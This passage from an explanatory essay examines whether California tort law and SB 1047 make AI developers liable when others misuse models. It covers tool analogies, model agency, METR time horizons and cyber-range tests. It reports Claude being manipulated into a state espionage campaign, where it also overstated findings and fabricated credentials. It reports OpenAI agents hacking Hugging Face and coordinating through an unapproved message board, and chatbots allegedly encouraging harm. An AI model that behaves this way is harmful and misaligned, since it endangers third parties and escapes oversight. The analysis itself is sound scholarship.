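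Some campaigners have since gone further than Wiener. The Future of Life Institute wrote a model bill that would apply the product liability rules of industries such as carmaking to AI developers. It also challenged the critics' claim about control more directly than Wiener or Weil had. According to the institute, whether a model helps a terrorist build a bioweapon depends on how its developer designed, trained, tested and safeguarded it, and frontier developers have "exclusive control" over all of this. Developers then use contracts to pass responsibility to the smaller firms that build on their models, which have little ability to test or repair them.

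If that is right, Ng's plan to regulate applications would often place the duty on a company that cannot carry it out. The institute's claim is most convincing for a model that stays on its developer's computers. With an open-weight model, the developer still chooses the training data and decides what to test before release, but anyone who downloads the model can alter its safety mechanisms.

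## What the law asks of makers of tools and parts

The hammer comparison assumes that under existing law, a toolmaker is not liable when someone else misuses the tool. This is almost always true of hammers in California, because nothing is wrong with the hammer. But the law does not exempt tools or products with many uses, and a company that sells a defective product may owe damages even when a criminal was the immediate cause of the injury.

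Most of these rules come from court decisions. The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and law professors, summarizes them in books called Restatements. These books do not bind courts, but California judges often follow them.

### Defects and foreseeable misuse

A California manufacturer is strictly liable when a defect in its product injures someone, but the injured person has to prove the defect. This rule is milder than Ng's imaginary law, which would also cover harm done with a motor that had no defect.

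A defect can be a flaw in a single unit, a dangerous design or the lack of a necessary warning. Design defects matter most for AI. The California Court of Appeal's *Lee v. Electric Motor Division* (1985) sets out the state's two tests for a defective design. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. It is also defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits.

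In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to products whose users know from everyday experience how safe they should be. Jurors don't need an expert to know that a hammer's head should not fly off. For a more complicated design, they have to weigh the risks against the benefits. The jury instructions in the California Court of Appeal's *Collins v. Navistar, Inc* (2013) list the considerations: how serious and how likely the potential harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been. Once the injured person shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The Restatement Third is more favorable to manufacturers. Under it, the injured person generally has to show that a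 reasonable alternative design existed.

Misuse does not automatically excuse the manufacturer. In *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson Corp.* (1972), the California Supreme Court agreed that a manufacturer should not be strictly liable for injuries from a use it could not reasonably foresee. But the court also held that vehicle manufacturers must allow for collisions, which are foreseeable even though they are not an intended use. Calvin's example of an engine that explodes when a driver misuses the car relies on the same principle.

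### Sound parts in other people's products

A motor usually reaches the public inside another product, so the component-parts rule applies. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the maker of a part is liable for harm from the finished product only if the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design and that integration made the product defective.

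*Lee* applied this rule to an actual electric motor. In 1979, Yong Lee lost a hand and part of her forearm in a meat grinder. She sued the motor's manufacturer, among others, arguing that a brake or clutch could have stopped the motor immediately. She conceded that a narrower throat or a safety device on the grinder would have prevented the accident. The California Court of Appeal ruled for the motor manufacturer. The grinder's designer had chosen a standard motor without asking for advice, and testified that "a motor is a motor". The manufacturer's agent knew that some of the motors would go into meat grinders, but this did not make the company responsible for how the grinders worked. The court thought the finished machine's maker was in the best position to protect people from it, which is also Ng's reason for regulating blenders instead of motors.

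The California Supreme Court explained the rule's limits most fully in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012). Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of an aircraft carrier in the 1960s and later died of a cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued two companies that had supplied the ship's valves and pumps. Other companies had made the asbestos insulation and replacement parts that O'Neil encountered, and the valves and pumps did not need asbestos to work. The court ruled for the suppliers even though they might have foreseen that the Navy would use asbestos with their products. It remarked that if foreseeability were enough, match manufacturers might have to warn people about igniting dynamite. The suppliers also had not profited from the asbestos and could not control what the Navy bought.

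The California Supreme Court said a company can still be liable if its own product contributes substantially to the harm, or if it participates substantially in creating a harmful combination of products. It contrasted the valves with the power tools in an earlier case, which were made only to grind metal and released toxic dust whenever people used them that way. The toolmakers could be liable even though other companies had supplied the metal and abrasive discs that produced the dust. The maker of a tool with no safe use is therefore in a weaker legal position than the maker of one that is sometimes dangerous.

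### When someone else commits a crime

A careless defendant can argue that another person's crime was a "superseding cause", an event so far beyond the risks the defendant should have foreseen that holding it liable would be unfair. Under the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the defendant must prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to exploit the situation it had created to commit that type of crime.

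The instruction's notes also quote section 449 of the Restatement Second of Torts, which covers conduct that is careless because it makes a crime likely. A locksmith who fits a broken lock cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar, because the purpose of a lock is to keep burglars out. But section 449 only applies to someone who was negligent. A shop that sells a sound crowbar to a burglar has ordinarily done nothing careless, so the burglar's victim has no claim against the shop under this section.

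California's courts have not always described in the same way how a later crime affects liability for earlier negligence. The Judicial Council of California's notes include a 1979 decision in which the court said the idea that crime always breaks the chain of causation has lost its "dogmatic rigidity". They also include a 1993 decision in which the court said that a crime will ordinarily supersede earlier negligence.

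*Collins* shows how far liability can extend. In 1997, a 15-year-old threw a 2.5-pound piece of concrete at a truck, and it went through the windshield and severely injured the driver, William Collins. He and his wife sued the truck's manufacturer, Navistar, arguing that a more swept-back windshield would have deflected the concrete. The jury accepted Navistar's defense that the crime was a superseding cause. The California Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because the jury instructions had required too much foresight. Jurors should have considered whether it was foreseeable that such objects would hit windshields, whatever the thrower's motive.

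The teenager's 12-year prison sentence did not end the claim against Navistar, which contradicts the view that only the wrongdoer can ever be responsible. Martin (2013), in *California Supreme Court's choice will increase costs to consumers*, criticized the decision after the state's highest court declined to review it, noting that manufacturers are not usually liable for other people's crimes. *Collins* also differs from the hammer analogy because the windshield was supposed to protect the victim, whereas a hammer used in an assault is the weapon.

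Hildenbrand's other example, the gunmaker Smith & Wesson, has special legal protection beyond the ordinary law that applies to toolmakers. After cities and victims had brought a series of lawsuits, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005, which blocks most suits against gunmakers over crimes committed with their guns.

### A hammer, a blender and a bomb

Hildenbrand was right about Stanley, because a manufacturer is not liable when someone commits murder with a sound hammer. The hammer's design is not defective, since it is as safe as consumers expect and a hammer too soft to hurt anyone would be no good for driving nails. The manufacturer can foresee that a few of its hammers will be used as weapons, but that alone does not make it liable. It does not need the superseding-cause defense, because it has done nothing wrong for the murder to supersede.

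If a blender's motor overheats and burns someone because the motor was faulty when it left the factory, the component-parts rule does not protect the motor's manufacturer. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products liability* describes a case in which a California court weighed the risks and benefits of an airbag component on its own, because the alleged defect was in the component. The burned person could also sue the blender company, which is liable for a defective part even if it bought the part from someone else. But if a good motor overheated only because the blender company had enclosed it without ventilation, the motor manufacturer would normally not be liable. It could be liable, though, if it had helped design the enclosure.

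Suppose someone buys an ordinary motor and builds it into a bomb. The motor is not defective, and its manufacturer had no part in designing the bomb. The buyer's crime is a further defense if the manufacturer had no reason to suspect him. The answer could change if the manufacturer had adapted the motor for the buyer, knowing what he was making. In an ordinary sale, though, the law already protects the manufacturer from liability, as Ng wanted. Wiener's negligently designed engine is closer to the motor that overheats, so Wiener's statement about engine makers and Ng's about bombs can both be correct.

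### A model used in a cyberattack

Suppose an attacker uses a model to shut down part of the power grid, and someone injured in the blackout sues the developer. It is uncertain whether the model counts as a product. On *Liability for AI Harms*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Weil said that courts typically treat software as a service and that product liability would not cover models given away for free. If he is right, product liability would not cover many open-weight models. The injured person could still sue for negligence.

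If a court treats the model as a product, the dispute will probably be about its design. A manufacturing defect would be something like shipping a copy with the wrong weights, Weil said, and a warning label would not stop an attacker. Few ordinary consumers know how a model should answer questions about a power station's control systems, so jurors would probably have to weigh risks against benefits. They might compare the model with one that refused such requests, and would have to count against the safer model any legitimate security work it would also refuse. In Weil's view, the developer would not be liable if no available design would have prevented the injury.

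Weil expects courts in negligence cases to ask a similarly narrow question: whether the developer neglected an available precaution that would have prevented the harm. He compares this to a road accident case, in which a court asks how carefully someone drove but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. A court might therefore never ask whether the developer should have released such a capable model. SB 1047 did address that decision by prohibiting release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

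The component-parts rule does not help a developer whose own chatbot the attacker used. If the attacker used another company's application, the developer could rely on *Lee* and argue that its model was a component without a defect. The injured person would reply that the instructions for the attack came from the model, not from anything the other company had added. *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties* (2016) offers a partial parallel. A foundry worker claimed that materials his employer had bought made him ill, and the California Supreme Court refused to apply the component-parts rule because his complaint was about the materials themselves, not a finished product containing them. A court could treat a model's instructions the same way, or as a neutral input that the application's maker should have controlled.

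Liability is harder to settle for an open-weight model because users can alter it. If the attacker had removed its safeguards, the developer could argue that the altered copy was no longer its product, much as the valve company had not supplied the asbestos parts in *O'Neil*. The injured person could answer that the dangerous ability was there from the start, and that safeguards anyone can easily remove are a design defect. Most of an altered model's capability comes from its original developer, whereas the replacement parts in *O'Neil* came from other companies.

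The developer would also blame the attacker. If it had tested the model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, it could hardly say that such an attack was unimaginable. But under *O'Neil*, foreseeing harm does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. California courts also consider how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury, how blameworthy that conduct is, how burdensome a duty would be, and whether insurance is available. The developer is in a worse position than the valve company because it made the model and may have profited from it. However, a duty to guard against crimes by strangers could be very burdensome.

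*Collins* is only of limited help to the injured person here. The standard instruction did not fit that case because the teenager had not thrown the concrete to exploit a weakness in the windshield. The grid attacker does exploit what the developer provided, so the developer has a better argument for the superseding-cause defense than Navistar did.

Under another rule, people who carry out abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, can be liable even if they take every precaution. Weil thinks courts could in principle apply this rule to training and deploying frontier models, but he does not expect them to, because judges would find it strange to treat software development this way.

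### Whether SB 1047 added liability

Wiener claimed that existing tort law was broader than SB 1047. Marcus reported in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, largely agreed. Ramakrishnan thought the bill mostly clarified liability that developers probably already faced. He considered this useful, since the law cannot deter people who do not know it applies to them.

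In its August 2 letter, Andreessen Horowitz disputed Wiener's claim, arguing that existing liability was limited because contracts govern most software use. It cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), in which a homeowner accused his bank of mishandling his requests to modify a loan. The California Supreme Court rejected his negligence claim under the economic-loss rule, which generally bars negligence suits over financial losses that do not result from injury or property damage.

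That argument works well against a business customer who loses money because a model gives bad answers, but it is weak against someone injured in a blackout, who has no contract with the developer and has suffered more than a financial loss. The economic-loss rule can also block claims that don't rest on a contract, however. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court held that local businesses could not recover income they had lost because of a months-long gas leak. Much of the cost of a major blackout would also be lost income. Existing law may therefore leave a large part of the damage uncompensated even if the developer was careless, so Wiener's comparison helps him less than it first appears to.

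The letter made a stronger case about what the bill added to existing law. Tort law does not generally require a software company to write a safety protocol, hire an auditor or report to the state before anyone has been hurt. Andreessen Horowitz objected that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to use, and that startups could suddenly lose access to a model if a court ordered its developer to shut it down. It also objected that the penalties depended on the cost of computing power rather than the victims' losses. The August amendments limited when the state could collect penalties but kept the duties and the penalty rates.

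The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March draft contains support for both sides. The draft would have required courts to disregard a developer's corporate structure in some circumstances, such as when the developer had arranged it to avoid liability unreasonably. It also would have required a new state office to propose jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a hazardous capability. Those suits would have relied on other law, so the drafters evidently expected ordinary tort claims to continue alongside state enforcement.

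Even without SB 1047, a careless developer might have had to pay for someone else's misuse. Wiener was right that ordinary law covered more developers, more kinds of harm and more possible plaintiffs than the bill did. But the bill would also have created new duties and a new way for the state to penalize developers, as Andreessen Horowitz argued.

### Steam boilers

Andreessen Horowitz also objected to regulating developers directly, writing that regulation in the technology industry usually begins when a product reaches consumers. Steam boilers are an older counterexample. A boiler can power a boat, a mill or a factory, so it is a technology in Ng's sense, and governments eventually regulated how manufacturers built boilers.

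American boiler regulation began with steamboats. After a series of explosions, Congress passed a law in 1838 that required inspectors to check steamboats' boilers but did not define what made a boiler safe. Standards varied by region, and accidents continued. A stricter law in 1852 specified which materials boilers could be made from and required pressure tests. On land, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 and killed 58 people. Two years later, the state created a board to write rules for building and inspecting boilers, whatever machinery they powered. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers later published a code that other states adopted.

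The steamboat laws could count as rules for an application, but the Massachusetts rules are harder to fit into Ng's scheme. They show that legislators can regulate a general source of power without listing everything people will do with it. However, a boiler is dangerous mainly because it can explode, and an inspector can test for that without knowing what the boiler will power, so it is more like the motor that overheats than the motor in the bomb. The history also partly supports Ng's preference for regulating use. The 1852 law did not prohibit steamboat racing, and in 1871 Congress created a central inspection service that could also limit how many passengers a boat carried.

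### What courts have done with AI products

The modern cases build on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which did not involve an AI model. Parents of two young men who died in a high-speed car crash sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, arguing that a feature displaying a user's speed encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 did not block the claim, because the parents were suing over the design of Snap's own product, not other people's posts. The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether the feature was defective.

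In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot application for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, treating the application as a product where she objected to its design but not where she objected to the ideas it expressed. The judge also let her pursue claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component, which suggests that the component-parts rule does not necessarily protect a company when another firm builds on its model or technology. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict on whether the design was defective.

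*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user who died by suicide. His family is relying on strict product liability and the consumer-expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death, saying that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it.

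*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California court order on coordinating claims against OpenAI, includes *Raine* in its list of cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported in February that a judge had agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits and had paused them until a trial judge took over. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) says the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and gave users information about harming themselves. Coordination brings related cases before one judge but does not settle whether ChatGPT is a defective product. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

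These suits mostly concern harm to the person using the chatbot, while the tool analogy is about users who harm others. One coordinated case is closer to the analogy. A former technology worker killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". A separate federal suit on behalf of his estate alleges that the chatbot validated his belief that she was spying on him. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reported in April 2026 that a judge had ruled that the state case was not a reason to dismiss or pause the federal suit. The ruling did not address whether OpenAI was responsible for the killing.

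Another case concerns harm that a court might still prevent. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued, and that a judge ordered it to stay blocked. A hammer manufacturer has no similar way to cut off a customer's use of a hammer it has already sold.

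Of these cases, a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University is the closest to the misuse that critics had in mind. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. A hammer manufacturer could make both arguments, but it would not face an allegation that its hammer had encouraged an attack.

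## Whether a model acts or is only used

The person swinging a hammer decides what to do with it. The tool analogy depends on the same being true of models, with the user making every decision that matters. One could reply that a model can make many of those decisions too. That reply can mean several things, with different consequences for who should pay for harm.

In the simplest case, delegation, an attacker tells a model to shut down a utility's control system, and the model carries out the dozens of steps required. A model has discretion when it chooses methods that its user did not. For example, the attacker might ask only for the utility's customer records, and the model might disable the control system to get them. Loss of control means that a model acts against what both its user and its developer want. An engineer at the utility might tell a model to inspect the control system without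 changing anything, and the model might cause a blackout anyway. Words like "choose" and "act" here describe what the program does and don't imply that it has or lacks a mind.

In a delegated attack, the culprit wanted the blackout, but where the model used its discretion, the culprit wanted a lesser crime. In the engineer's case there is no culprit, so the critics' premise that the law should target the wrongdoer does not apply.

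### The clause on limited human oversight

One of SB 1047's critical harms was damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. Under the California Legislature's final text, this depended on how much "oversight, intervention, or supervision" people exercised, not on what they wanted. The provision could therefore cover cases where people delegated a task to the model, left it discretion or lost control of it, but not cases where the user closely supervised each step. An early draft referred to a model acting "autonomously", which a developer could more easily have read as excluding anything a person had ordered.

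The clause added little for the grid attack, because the bill separately covered cyberattacks by a model on critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was supervising. It mattered more for other crimes, such as large-scale theft, and for accidents like the engineer's, which might not count as attacks. It would also have been awkward to apply, because it covered only crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and the text did not explain how a court should look for these in a program. The same act, such as opening a circuit breaker, can be sabotage or routine maintenance depending on why someone does it.

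The bill's reporting rules dealt with unrequested behavior more directly. They counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. That describes loss of control and probably discretion, but not delegation. Other items on the list covered malicious and unauthorized use. A participant in an online discussion of an early draft approved of separating autonomous behavior from misuse, arguing that drastic measures such as a full shutdown make more sense when the model is the problem than when a user is.

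The bill also accounted for the fact that a model gets some of its ability to act from other people after training. Developers' tests had to address later modifications, including giving the model access to tools. A model without a network connection can describe an attack but cannot carry it out, so whoever connects it shares responsibility for what it can do.

SB 53, a 2025 California bill, separated these dangers more clearly. The California Assembly's analysis lists cyberattacks and serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight as one kind of catastrophic risk, and a model evading its developer's or user's control as another.

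### The person who starts the model

The critics answer that a person still starts and directs a model. In the same online discussion, someone defended the tool analogy by saying that models are not sentient and that users control every bit fed into a model. Midha's description of models as neutral technology suggests a similar view.

This is a good answer when someone delegates a task to a model. Someone who starts a long chain of events in order to black out a city is responsible for the blackout, however little they do afterward. But controlling what goes into a model is different from controlling what it does. A user who types one sentence has not specified the hundreds of steps that follow, and may not understand them. The answer is weakest for loss of control, where the model does something that the person who started it did not want.

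In 2024, though, the evidence for loss of control was thin. The California Assembly's analysis that June praised the bill as a safeguard against people losing control of AI systems, which it suggested could lead to human extinction. No model at the time had done anything close to that, and LeCun and Midha dismissed such worries as science fiction. They were right that the danger was speculative, but a law requiring tests before release is meant for dangers that have not yet appeared.

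### The length of tasks models complete

Giving a model longer and longer tasks is one way to find out how much of a plan it can supply. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of this called the time horizon. The paper came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which has roughly this form:

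p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon, and b describes how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a chance of one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

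Performance also varies a lot around the average. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR added GPT-5 to its results in August 2025, a year after the legislature passed SB 1047. By May 2026, it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the length of tasks the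 best models could complete had doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

These results are relevant to how much discretion a model has, as well as how much work people can delegate to it. METR does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them separately. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault. The user cannot dictate those steps in advance, so a model that finishes the job has chosen many of them itself. However, the horizon is little evidence about loss of control, because it measures success at a goal that someone else set.

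The figures need some caution. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's results with data on how models perform inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

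Models are also weaker at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. This supports the critics' view that people still decide what is worth doing. But it is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker already knows what he wants to do and needs help only with how to do it.

### The espionage campaign

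People and a model can divide the work of an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's model, Claude, against roughly 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

The human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps. They decided when to move from reconnaissance to a break-in, whether to use stolen credentials to get further into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

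The percentage measures effort rather than importance, and the humans' 10 to 20 percent included the decisions for which a court would most readily hold someone responsible. The humans had also built the software that organized the campaign, and they persuaded Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms testing clients' defenses. Hildenbrand could fairly say that these people were the wrongdoers, like someone who commits an assault with a hammer.

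But Claude worked out which credentials opened which systems, and it sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Someone using a hammer or a motor has to do that kind of planning themselves. The campaign is therefore good evidence that people delegated work to Claude and let it decide details within a plan they had approved.

### Actions nobody asked for

Claude also overstated its findings during the campaign and occasionally made up data. For example, it reported credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Neither the attackers nor Anthropic wanted this, but it looks more like ordinary error than loss of control.

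A 2026 incident is harder to explain that way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks over many steps, hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days and coordinated the attack through a message board that nobody had approved. One incident is far from human extinction, but it is enough to make "science fiction" a poor description of the general worry.

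The tool analogy also fits badly when a model attacks someone without being asked to. The developer cannot blame the user for the attack, so the dispute is between whoever trained the model and whoever set it running. The From the New World post, which opposed SB 1047, accepted that a carmaker may be liable when a car malfunctions. By the same reasoning, its author should accept that a developer may be liable when a model attacks someone unprompted.

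### Employees, agents and animals

An employer generally has to pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The usual reasons are that the employer directs the work and profits from it. A model's closest equivalent to an employer is usually the user or the business that has put it to work, not the developer. Comparing a model to an employee therefore mostly helps the bill's critics.

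The developer is more like an agency that supplies workers. Such an agency is not normally liable for a crime its client orders, but it may be liable if it carelessly sends someone it should have known was dangerous. A participant in the online discussion of SB 1047 imagined an agency advertising very clever staff who would do anything they were told, even help with crimes, and thought the police would be right to investigate. The comparison supports a duty of care for developers, but not strict liability.

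Employees and other human agents also sometimes ignore their instructions. An employer usually does not have to pay for harm an employee causes after abandoning the job for his own purposes, though it may still be liable for carelessness in hiring or supervising him. The victim can still sue the employee. A model has no money and cannot be sued, so applying this exception to a model that departed from its instructions could leave the victim with nobody to sue.

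Animals are a better comparison because they too act without instructions and cannot be sued. Someone who keeps a wild animal is generally strictly liable for the harm its dangerous nature causes. The keeper of a domestic animal is traditionally strictly liable only if they knew or had reason to know that it was unusually dangerous, although a California statute makes dog owners liable for most bites even without such knowledge. An owner cannot escape these rules by saying that the dog acted on its own, and someone who orders a dog to attack is responsible for the attack.

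These rules mainly place liability on the animal's keeper rather than its breeder. A developer that runs a model on its own computers is in some ways the model's keeper, since it can monitor the model and shut it down. Someone who downloads an open-weight model becomes the keeper of that copy. But the developer shaped the model's behavior far more deliberately than a breeder shapes a dog's, which is a reason to hold the developer partly liable even after it no longer controls the model.

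A model's agency therefore does not always shift responsibility to the same party. When a user delegates an attack to a model, the user remains fully responsible, and the developer should help pay for the harm only if it was careless. When a model chooses harmful means its user did not ask for, the developer's training and testing deserve more scrutiny, though a user who gave the model dangerous tools and stopped watching it may also be at fault. If the model acts against everyone's wishes, the developer has the most to explain, unless someone else altered the model or ignored clear warnings.

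### California's rule on autonomous AI

California has since settled part of this question by statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

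The statute was largely a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, found no example of a defendant successfully using the argument. Air Canada had tried it in British Columbia after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for people traveling to a funeral. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The committee wanted to preserve the principle that people are responsible for the harm they cause "regardless of the sophistication or autonomy of the tools they use". Like the critics of SB 1047, it called AI a tool, but it drew the opposite conclusion.

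CalChamber and TechNet, a technology industry group, worried that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation or to other people's fault. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments in September 2025 clarified which defenses and evidence remained available. The final text allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

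After an attack on the power grid, AB 316 would therefore stop the developer from blaming the model. The developer could still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, or ask the jury to assign most of the fault to the attacker. The statute matters more in the engineer's case, where there is no attacker to blame. Even there, the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do, which in practice may be close to the defense the legislature abolished. The injured person would still have to prove every element of the claim, including that the developer was careless or the model defective.

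## Whether danger lies in the model or in its use

A developer that cannot blame its model can still argue that the model was harmless until someone misused it. Ng took this argument from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who made the most careful case for it. Their argument is stronger than the hammer comparison because it explains why a developer may not be able to build a model that helps only honest users.

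### What a model cannot know about a request

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) used phishing as their main example in *AI safety is not a model property*. In small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails to a particular person. Such an email might only tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask her to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the attacker never has to give it to the model. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, which would also stop people from using it for ordinary marketing.

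The same problem arises elsewhere, because a person planning harm can leave out whatever would reveal the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor thought most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering work to avoid ever helping a bioterrorist. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterward.

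They concluded that the main defenses belong where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners, for example, can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. They also thought policymakers had settled "rather arbitrarily" on 10^26 operations as the point at which a model becomes risky enough to regulate. SB 1047 used the same number.

Narayanan and Kapoor allowed a few exceptions. AI-generated sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They first listed sexual images of adults made without consent too, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether someone has consented. They still thought developers could reasonably make models refuse to generate any nudity, because they considered the loss of innocent uses acceptable.

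A model's lack of context therefore does not settle whether it should comply. The decision also depends on how much harm a refusal would prevent and how much honest work it would block. It would be absurd for a model to refuse to write any emails. Refusing to write working attack code for a power station's control system would block far less honest work, though it would hinder the engineers who test such systems for weaknesses.

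### Capability, safeguards and harm

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. This view is easier to apply when capability, safeguards and harm are distinguished. A capability is something a model can do when nothing restrains it. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account checks between a user and that capability. Whether harm results also depends on who is using the model and how well the target is defended.

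Ng was right in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that nobody can judge a blender's safety by examining its motor. But power is a property of the motor itself. The manufacturer can measure it on a test bench, and it limits what anyone can build with the motor. Ng's prediction that manufacturers afraid of liability would make tiny motors depends on this limit, since their only reason to do so would be that a tiny motor can do little damage.

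A model's ability to break into a well-defended network on its own is a comparable property. It does not determine whether a blackout will happen, but every copy of the model has it, and an evaluator can test for it before release.

The model also contributes more to the grid attack than to the phishing example. A phishing email is easy to write and useless without the attachment. A model that finds a way into the utility's network, writes the attack code and runs it supplies most of what an unskilled attacker lacks. Unlike writing the email, this work is not harmless on its own, though the attacker can still hide its purpose, as the spies who used Claude did by posing as security testers.

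Narayanan and Kapoor supported testing that would give early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do. One example was an AI system that could automate a complex cyberattack, from gathering information to hiding the traces. They wanted outsiders to lead the tests because they doubted that developers would look hard enough. A company that found such an ability would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model people could use for attacks. SB 1047 dealt with part of this problem by requiring developers to test their models and keep records that would let others repeat the tests.

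Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that developers should, morally, bear some of the costs of harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones, but the two saw no legal way to make developers do so. Their argument therefore does not by itself support Midha's "zero liability at the model layer."

### Breaking into a simulated company

Evaluators often use a cyber range, a simulated network, to measure a model's ability to attack computers. They give the model a starting point and a goal, then leave it to work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, has used a series of increasingly difficult ranges.

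In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

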